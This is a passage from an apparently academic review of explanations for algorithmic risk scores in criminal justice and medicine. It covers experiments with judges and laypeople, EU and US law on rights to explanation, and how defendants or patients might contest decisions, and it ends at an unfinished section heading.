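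Yacoby and colleagues hoped that judges would use the counterfactuals to learn about the tool. If one more missed court date changes the recommendation from monthly phone calls to home detention, the tool may be too sensitive to that input. One judge said that such a jump would raise doubts about the calculation. The rest saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training explains this, because judges often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but not what would have happened if the defendant's past had been different.

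A judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one might jail someone for it. The study cannot show how often that would happen, because each judge assessed only four or five cases on paper. It also did not test whether judges notice wrong scores. The Public Safety Assessment is simple enough to calculate by hand, so an explanation might matter more for a model whose workings judges could not otherwise discover.

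Several judges paid little attention to the score and looked first at the charge and the defendant's record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk tools in *Man and Machine* and conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when overriding them improves the decision. An explanation that exposes the score's mistakes would not change the decision of a judge who already ignores the score.

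### Experiments with the public

Most other experiments on explained risk scores recruit members of the public, who read a defendant's details and predict whether the person will reoffend. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation in this task and in predicting the type of trees in a forest. They tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. The effects depended on how much people knew about the subject, and many explanations did none of these things when people knew little.

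*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested interactive explanations, which let people change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changes. It found that no type of explanation made people's predictions of reoffending better or worse. Interactive explanations did not significantly reduce how often people agreed with the model's wrong predictions, but people were more likely to call the model useful when they had them.

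Written explanations may work better if software adapts them to the user. *From Text to Trust* (2025) used a language model to write an analysis of each case and an algorithm to decide how to present it. In the recidivism task, people using this system were more accurate than people working alone and people shown the analysis in several simpler ways. The paper does not list the difference from the control group as significant for this task, but it does for predicting income.

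In the most recent experiment, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from altered COMPAS data. Participants decided alone, with a recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the model's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. They calculated the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for black and white candidates, then averaged these differences across participants.

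| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The gap may have shrunk because the number of decisions doubled at each step, though Daish and colleagues attribute the decline to fairer decisions. A gap based on four people of each race is much noisier than one based on sixteen. The last row shows the average gap for an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time at random, and chance alone would produce almost the same decline. Daish and colleagues say that the unequal numbers had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand, but by this calculation they could account for the whole result.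 A proper test of the charts would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

The experiment also could not show whether explanations help people catch mistakes. The researchers designed the recommendations to be right only half of the time and generated the bias charts at random, so the charts carried no information about which recommendations were wrong.

### What lay participants can show

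Only one of these five experiments on explained risk scores, by Yacoby and colleagues, used judges, and it had no comparison group. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that experiments on risk tools in general seldom involve real decision-makers.

Studies of laypeople can still reveal some general tendencies. If laypeople misread a chart, a judge without statistical training may too. Yacoby and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which laypeople were more willing to raise their estimate of risk in response to a tool when the defendant was black, and field studies that found a similar pattern in judges. One judge in their own study reported readily accepting the lowest and highest scores but examining the middle ones more closely, which matched an earlier finding about laypeople.

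Other results from laypeople are unlikely to transfer to judges. Laypeople in a recidivism experiment usually have a short list of facts, while a judge hears from lawyers and may see remorse or a gang tattoo. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that such details may improve a judge's prediction or distract from it. Laypeople are also asked only to predict an arrest, while a judge has to weigh the law, public safety and the defendant's liberty. The judges ignored counterfactuals because they must decide about the person in front of them, a reason that came from their role and might never have appeared in a study of the public.

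Experiments with the public also often test whether an explanation makes a decision seem fair. Yacoby and colleagues cite Dodge and colleagues (2019) among those who found that the way an explanation is presented can change how fair the decision seems. A defendant's sense of fairness matters, but a judge could find a score fair and still fail to notice that it was wrong. To measure whether explanations help judges notice errors, researchers would have to give judges both correct and deliberately faulty scores, and show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the judges, as Jabbour and colleagues did with clinicians.

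## What does the law require to be explained?

An institution may have a legal duty to provide an explanation even if it does not help a judge or doctor catch mistakes. European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. From late 2027 it will also require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to tell the institutions that use them how to interpret the output. The United States has no such general right, so what a defendant or doctor can find out depends on court rulings and on rules for particular products.

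### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most uses of personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. An institution can base such decisions on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

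Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but is not legally binding. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, and France and Hungary wrote one into their national laws.

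A doctor or judge who reads a score and then decides does not seem to be making a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that less certain in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

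The CJEU disagreed. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If the score had not counted as a decision, the woman could not have got the information from anyone, because the lender did not have it and the agency would not have had to give it to her.

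The judgment concerned lending, where a low score nearly always led to a refusal, and it did not specify how heavily a decision must rely on the score. A hospital that sent home every patient who scored below a cut-off would be in much the same position as the lender, but one whose doctors often overruled the model would not. The sonographers in the study by Nicolson and colleagues, who moved their estimates about two-thirds of the way towards the model's, fall somewhere in between. If the reasoning extends to medicine, a patient's right to an explanation is strongest where doctors follow the model most closely.

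### The procedure "actually applied"

In February 2025, the CJEU decided in CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment.

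An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The Vienna court that then had to enforce the ruling needed to know what the agency should hand over. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF reports that the Vienna court thought CK should receive at least her data, the mathematical formula behind the score and the values the agency had assigned to her.

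The CJEU put more weight on whether the customer could understand the information. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm would not be enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. CDBF points out that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either. But it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. CDBF reads the judgment as creating a genuine right to an explanation.

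A company can still claim that the information contains a trade secret, but it must then give the information, including any weights it wants to keep secret, to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The CJEU did not rule on LIME, SHAP or any other method, so whether a post hoc explanation would be enough is a matter of inference. Counterfactual explanations come closest to what the court described, and they are true of the model because they come from running it. The shares SHAP assigns to each input are also correct by their own definition, but a customer could easily mistake them for the effect of changing one fact.

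The requirement to explain the procedure "actually" applied is harder to meet with explanations that come from a substitute model. The substitute models that Lakkaraju and colleagues tested on bail data often gave a different answer from the network, so an agency that relied on one would sometimes describe a procedure it had not applied.

Counterfactuals have a different weakness, which is that the company chooses which ones to send, and a model with hundreds of inputs may have a great many. The company could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have helped, and leave out that a different postcode would have helped too, which might have prompted a complaint about discrimination.

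### What lawyers found missing

State and colleagues showed real explanations to people who work on AI and law. In their invented case, a bank uses a large collection of decision trees, trained on German credit data, to predict the risk of lending to a customer. It grants credit if the predicted risk is below 0.5 and then sends the customer an explanation. The experts saw SHAP values and the output of DiCE and LORE. DiCE produces several different counterfactuals, and LORE gives the rule that led to the decision and a rule that would have led to the opposite one. Nine experts completed a questionnaire as if they were the bank's in-house legal adviser, and the researchers also held six interviews.

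The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by how well an explanation would let the customer exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision.

Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which State and colleagues cite, recommends that an institution tell people which categories of data it uses and why, how it builds a profile from them, and why the profile is relevant to the decision. In the guidance's example of a loan application, the lender also tells the applicant that it regularly tests its scoring methods to keep them fair and effective. A customer might need this information in addition to a SHAP chart, which shows the inputs that received credit for one score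 but not why the bank considers age relevant to lending or whether anyone has tested the model.

Some of this information is easy to add. State and colleagues describe an earlier project on loan decisions in which researchers and regulators identified 13 categories of explanation. The project's written explanation covered eight of them and included how the data was collected. Feature attributions cannot supply that information because they are computed only from the model's inputs and outputs.

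We cannot generalise from nine lawyers considering a bank loan to courts and hospitals. But the scenario was favourable, since it assumed that the bank gave explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them. The vendor of a secret risk score might withhold explanations or manipulate them. State and colleagues also cite a survey which found that only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested on people, so developers of the rest have little evidence that a customer would find the explanations intelligible, as the CJEU requires.

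### Police, prosecutors and prisons

Most data that police, prosecutors and prisons use in dealing with crime fall under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680). Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 14 lets people find out which data an authority holds about them, why, and who has received them. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require information about the "logic involved" in automated decisions, and states can restrict access to protect an investigation. The directive mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, in Recital 38.

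A European prisoner with a risk score therefore cannot simply rely on Dun & Bradstreet, which interprets the GDPR. The prisoner can usually ask to see the data and to have errors corrected. That right would have let Glenn Rodriguez correct the false answer used in his COMPAS score, but would not have given him the weights used to calculate it.

The CJEU has taken a stricter view of one kind of police model. In Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19), a 2022 case about screening airline passengers' data for links to terrorism and serious crime, it warned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. It ruled that authorities could not use self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human intervention, and it did not suggest that adding an explanation would make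 such systems acceptable.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including several in law enforcement and the courts. Annex I lists product safety laws, including those on medical devices. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent safety assessment.

In the European Commission's current text of the Act, *Article 13* sets out the duties of providers, which develop or supply a system, to deployers, the institutions that use it. Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that may create risks. The instructions must also cover the system's ability to explain its output,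 but only "where applicable".

A provider could therefore meet much of Article 13 with test results and a clear account of the system's limits. A tool that adds up points with published weights might need no separate explanation method. For a black box, a post hoc explanation could help the provider comply. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explanation techniques as one way to help meet the article.

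*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to overrule it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of over-reliance ("automation bias" in the Act). But the article sets no test of whether overseers catch mistakes. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models misled clinicians even though they had heat maps and were free to ignore the models. A provider could therefore point to its heat maps as an interpretation tool without showing that they work.

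Article 86 gives patients and defendants a right to an explanation of certain decisions, whereas Articles 13 and 14 do not entitle them to any information. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

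Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes part. But it requires an explanation of the decision, which may not include much about the model. A prison could say that a tool had rated a prisoner as a moderate risk and that this rating had ruled out parole. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner whose score barred him from a parole hearing, already knew that much. Courts will have to decide whether the "main elements" of such a decision include the facts behind the score. If those facts are not included, the prison could comply without any post hoc explanation. If they are, a feature attribution might help, but the prison would still have to describe what its staff had considered.

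Article 86 also has gaps. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure, so it does not cover a network that reads chest X-rays if the network is high-risk only as a medical device. Annex III does include some medical uses, such as triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health care. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that, for such reasons, the article may have limited practical effect beside the GDPR.

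In criminal justice, the GDPR's right to an explanation is mostly unavailable, but Article 86 of the AI Act will apply to many systems. In medicine, the GDPR applies, but its right to an explanation usually covers only solely automated decisions, and Article 86 excludes much of the software. A patient whose radiologist relies partly on a network may have no right under either law to learn how the network reached its output.

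### When the AI Act's duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed many of these duties in July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates are now as follows.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86 formally applies | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14 apply to Annex III systems, such as those for law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 apply to Annex I systems, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
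| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 |

The postponement did not change the date for Article 86, because the Act's general start date stayed the same, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. But nobody can use the right yet, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission acknowledged in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments about the proposed delay, that Article 86 might formally apply but would have no practical effect in the meantime.

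The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers further copies of the same unchanged model. Systems for public authorities, including police forces and public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private hospital could keep using an unchanged model without the new duties.

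### Secret scores in American courts

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited the use of COMPAS scores without requiring anyone to explain them. Eric Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. The court replied that he could check the answers and the criminal record used to calculate it.

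That reply covers only the inputs, and Loomis, like Rodriguez, could not learn the weights. The CJEU's judgment in Dun & Bradstreet requires more, because a customer must be able to understand which data the company used and how.

The Wisconsin court instead required written warnings in any report that gives a COMPAS score to a sentencing judge. The warnings tell the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weights the factors
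- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet checked the tool against data from Wisconsin's own population
- the tool was designed for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing

A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. These rules limit the harm a wrong score can do. But the warnings are the same for every defendant, so they can't help a judge tell which scores are wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

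Defendants have had more success when software provides evidence of guilt. TrueAllele is a commercial program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence's experts access to its source code so they could challenge its reliability, under an order protecting the company's secrets. In State v. Arteaga (2023), the same court gave a defendant access to details of the facial recognition search that had identified him, including the software's error rates. In People v. Wakefield (2022), however, New York's highest court upheld a conviction based partly on TrueAllele although the defence had not seen the code. The court relied on studies that had validated the program.

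All three cases depended on access to the software or evidence of its accuracy, and none on a post hoc explanation. An expert with the source code can rerun the program on altered samples, which a SHAP chart from the vendor would not allow. The cases also concerned evidence at trial, where a defendant has stronger rights to challenge the prosecution than at sentencing, so a defendant sentenced using a risk score cannot count on the same access.

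### Clinical software in the United States

In US medicine, an explanation can help a product avoid regulation. Under a 2016 amendment to federal law, if software that advises clinicians meets all of several conditions, it is not a medical device and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

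The FDA issued guidance on this exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe the algorithm's logic in plain language, along with the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. A list of SHAP values would not provide most of this information. Heat maps could not bring an X-ray network within the exemption either, because another condition excludes any software that analyses medical images.

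In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine learning that does count as a medical device. Under these non-binding principles, developers should tell users about the device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". That qualifier allows for useful devices whose logic no one can describe.

Federal rules on health records also favour facts about testing. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic record systems have had to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, its training data, its performance in outside tests and the steps taken to make it fair. These items describe the tool as a whole, so a doctor could read all 31 without learning why a particular patient received a high score. In December 2025 the US health department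 proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

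## Can a defendant or patient use an explanation to contest a decision?

Lawmakers want people to receive explanations partly so that they can challenge decisions. Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reversed if it is wrong. A prisoner denied parole because of a high score needs evidence that the denial was a mistake. Whether a post hoc explanation provides that evidence depends on who chose the explanation and what it can prove.

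### When interests conflict

Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are of little use to people whose interests conflict with those of the institution providing the explanations.

1. People can use an explanation to contest a decision only if the explanation is true.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for an output. There are many facts about how the output responds to the inputs, and each explanation method selects some of them.
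3. The institution can therefore choose among many defensible explanations, and it has a motive to choose one that is hard to challenge.
4. The person cannot show that the institution chose wrongly, because there is no correct explanation to compare with.

Experiments on standard datasets show how much choice developers have over explanations. In one dataset, which describes loan applicants by 20 features, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a large collection of decision trees performed about equally well and made the same prediction 94% of the time. But SHAP could explain the two models quite differently even when they made the same prediction for a patient. A developer can therefore influence the explanations just by choosing between two good models. Researchers have also built models whose explanations hide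 which inputs they use.

Ambiguity in explanations does less harm when everyone wants the same thing. A developer looking for a fault can try several explanation methods and test the results, and nobody gains by hiding the fault. A company that sells a skin-cancer tool to doctors deals with them repeatedly, so it loses their trust if its explanations keep turning out wrong. But a defendant may receive only one explanation of one score, which gives the provider less reason to be careful.

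Health care becomes adversarial when money or blame is at stake. An insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment benefits from an explanation that the patient can't dispute. Or suppose a radiologist misses a tumour after a network rates the scan as normal. The hospital and the patient both wanted the right diagnosis, but once the patient sues for malpractice, they can disagree about whether relying on the network was reasonable, and each side would prefer a heat map that supports its case. The hospital can run the network and try several explanation methods, but the patient usually can't.

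A court could remove some of this discretion by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the reference population in advance, so that a vendor could not pick the most convenient explanation for each defendant. The vendor would still choose the model and its training data, and a fixed method could still mislead everyone in the same way. Bordt and colleagues also object that supervising explanations is a roundabout way to supervise a model. An examiner has to run the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and could use the same access to test the model for discrimination directly.

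### Recourse and contestability

An honest provider may also be unable to give people the evidence they need to contest a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contestability from recourse, which is guidance on how to get a better decision in future. Recourse assumes the decision was right. For example, a prisoner whose risk really is high might take a course that lowers both the risk and the score. A prisoner who contests the decision claims that the risk was low all along, and should not have to change anything.

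They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose a parole board wants to release everyone who will not reoffend. It can't know who they are, so it accepts some risk and refuses parole only when a model puts the chance of reoffending above 50%. A refusal might then be open to challenge at four levels, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
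|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | This prisoner would not have reoffended | Important facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | People with this prisoner's characteristics reoffend at a rate of 50% or less | Wrong input data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision for someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound expectation |
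| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar, though the decision may be right | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound expectation |

Anchors is a later method by the creators of LIME. It finds a rule, such as "under 25 with three or more arrests", under which similar cases almost always get the same output.

A defendant or patient can use an explanation to find a mistake only by comparing it with an expectation about how the model should behave. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on credit records. It rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower, so something in the model is wrong. They deliberately used a poor tree, which was right about 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right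 about 70%.

The approval at 1,382 might be the mistake, so the bank was not necessarily wrong to refuse the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a numerical example, which can be adapted to parole. Suppose a prisoner's true chance of staying out of trouble equals the share of a training course they have completed, and the board should release anyone whose chance is above 50%. A faulty model estimates this chance by doubling the completed share for prisoners who have completed less than half of the course, and doubling the uncompleted share for everyone else.

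| Share of course completed | True chance of success | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Release |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | Release | Release |

A prisoner who was refused release after completing 20% of the course learns from a counterfactual that 26% would have been enough. The prisoner objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. The objection is correct, but the board should have refused both. For the prisoner who has completed 60%, LIME would show that doing more of the course lowers the estimated chance of success. This effect is backwards, and the model's estimates for similar people are wrong, but the decision to release this prisoner is right.

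The Anchors example is less convincing. In the parole version, a prisoner has completed 55% of the course, and Anchors finds that the model releases everyone between 25% and 75%. This conflicts with a sound rule that nobody below 50% should get parole, but the rule does not apply to this prisoner, who is above 50%. If a decision did break a sound rule that applied to a prisoner, the prisoner could show that it was wrong from the rule and the decision alone, without Anchors.

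Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge, but they consider it weak evidence because most models make errors somewhere.

### Three better grounds

They propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. In a toy example, a 24-year-old prisoner has three arrests on file and a risk score of 70. The parole board reads the score as a 70% chance of reoffending, so it refuses parole.

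The first ground is wrong input data. Suppose one of the arrests belongs to someone else with the same name. With two arrests, the score is 30, and the board should grant parole. The board could reject this conclusion only by doubting the model it used to refuse parole. But some errors don't change the result. If the file listed five arrests and one was wrong, the score would still be 70. The prisoner therefore needs to see the data and run the model again with the correction, which Glenn Rodriguez could not do. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access and would limit it to a small number of relevant inputs.

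The second ground is predictive multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its starting weights. Suppose the prisoner's record is correct, and the prison service trains 100 models in the same way except for such choices. All predict about equally well overall, but 60 put this prisoner above the 50% limit and 40 put the prisoner below it. If refusal is the right decision, 40 of the models are wrong. If release is right, 60 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this prisoner. In general,

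chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share of models that favour refusal and the share that favour release

The limit is highest, at 50%, when the models split evenly. If a board then relies on one of these models, an arbitrary choice of model decides the case.

This ground is weaker than the first because it doesn't show which decision is right. Most of the 100 models' results still support refusal, and someone has to decide how much disagreement justifies a reversal. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because if police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct, all 100 models may learn the same distortion and give the same wrong answer. The prison service could also hide disagreement by training models that are nearly alike, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random from all plausible ones, without looking at the person's data.

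The third ground is evidence the model left out. The toy score uses only age and arrests. Suppose the prisoner has had a spinal injury since the last arrest and can no longer walk. The score might be accurate for 24-year-olds with three arrests in general but far too high for this prisoner. Nobody can calculate exactly how much the injury lowers the risk, because the model has no input for it, so the prisoner has to persuade the board. Calvin Alexander's disabilities were evidence of this kind, but Louisiana law prevented the parole board from considering them.

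Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a proof that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than those based on less, provided the estimates are the best possible. The proof works only for a limit of 50%, which implies that a needless detention and a mistaken release are equally bad. Suppose a board has a limit of 20% and considers 300 prisoners who each seem to have a 10% risk. It releases them all, and 30 reoffend. If new evidence had shown that 100 of them had a 30% risk and the others none, the board would have detained the 100, including 70 who would not have reoffended, and so made 70 mistakes instead of 30. This is still an improvement by the board's own standards, because a 20% limit implies that a mistaken release is four times as bad as a needless detention. But extra evidence can lead a board to detain harmless prisoners it would otherwise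 have released.

The three grounds require the institution to share data, run its model on request and listen to new evidence, but none of them requires LIME, SHAP or Anchors. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the institution wants to live up to its own standards. They leave open who would supply the evidence, and who would mediate, if it did not.

### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactual explanations partly because such explanations "could be helpful for contesting decisions". Huang and Grote (2026) quote this claim in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* and examine when it holds. Counterfactuals are also easy to generate and understand.

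Huang and Grote also accept weaker evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. It need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, rather than be strong enough to overturn the decision. An error near someone's case might meet this lower standard, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. "If you had been white, the tool would have rated you low risk" is a statement about the person's own case, and it can justify a challenge however accurate the model is. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside. But the institution has to provide the right counterfactual. One meant for recourse should involve something the person can change, such as taking a course, while evidence of discrimination usually involves something they can't, such as race or age. A model might also treat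 someone differently only for being both black and male, so varying each characteristic separately is not enough. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023. If the model uses postcode as a substitute for race and never receives race itself, there is no race input to change.

A counterfactual can also show that a generally accurate pattern does not fit a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, his risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But this patient has thalassaemia, and people with this inherited blood disorder tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern does not apply to him. Huang and Grote point out that he would need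 considerable medical knowledge to make this argument. Even if he is right about the pattern, the prediction might still be correct, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. A borrower might learn that they would have got a loan if their debt had been below a certain amount, and realise that their true debt already is. But the error could be in any input, and the counterfactual might concern a different one. Huang and Grote recommend that the institution ask people to confirm their records instead.

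They propose letting people choose several counterfactual questions to put to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. A prisoner could then ask about a disputed arrest, and the prison service could not avoid the question by explaining something else. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could reveal private information or let someone reconstruct the model. The case workers would also cost money.

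This proposal resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, and it answers part of the objection from Bordt and colleagues. They accept that an examiner's tests may look much like explanations, but say the important difference is who designs and runs them. However, a few questions about one prisoner could not show whether a tool treats whole groups unfairly.

Huang and Grote mostly assume that the model makes the decision alone. When a judge or doctor has the final say, the affected person also needs to know how that human used the output. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) add that people need to know a system's purpose, not just how it weighs the inputs. For example, a Louisiana prisoner could argue that TIGER's creators did not design it to rule out parole, but could not learn this from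 a counterfactual.

### Explaining an unfavourable ruling

An explanation may also affect whether people want to contest a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

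| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested 4,250 people in three scenarios and found that giving reasons made automated public decisions seem fairer. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) reports experimental evidence that people see less difference in fairness between human and AI judges when the AI's rulings are easier to interpret.

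Fewer appeals can be good or bad for accountability, depending on which appeals disappear. Suppose 20 of 100 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and 10 of the 20 people affected would appeal without an explanation. If explanations reduce appeals against right and wrong rulings alike by a fifth, 8 of those 20 people would appeal, and two more wrong rulings would go unchallenged. If explanations instead help people recognise mistakes, the total number of appeals could fall while the number against wrong rulings rises. The press release does not report whether people responded differently to right and wrong rulings.

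It does report that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect is valuable in itself, and people who have lost fairly may be glad to avoid a hopeless appeal. But a court can also show respect with an inaccurate explanation. So a court that wants fewer appeals has a reason to provide explanations whether or not they are faithful to the model. This is the conflict of interest that worries Bordt and colleagues.

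The participants were also imagining a ruling, and people who say they intend to appeal may not do so. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed research on AI in the UK justice system and found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process.

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people challenge wrong credit decisions and accept correct ones. They randomly assigned 8,860 adults to one of four kinds of explanation. Participants imagined themselves as the applicant in five invented applications, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers. Some of the decisions were wrong because of incorrect data, and others because of a flaw in the algorithm's logic.

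People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions, but on average they judged them worse. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have hidden the errors, or led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rules instead of whether the rules made sense. The best explanation on average was a plain description of all the data available to the algorithm. It helped people challenge flawed logic, such as a failure to use a relevant fact, but made them worse at spotting incorrect data. A prison that sends someone a long list of inputs may therefore do little to expose an error like the one in Rodriguez's file, unless it also asks the person to check each answer.

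## Should high-stakes models be interpretable from the start, or tested instead?

Critics of post hoc explanations disagree about what should replace them. Rudin wants courts and hospitals to use models that people can understand. Other critics, most of them writing about medicine, would use the most accurate available model, even if it is a black box, and demand better evidence that it works.

### A rule list for re-arrest

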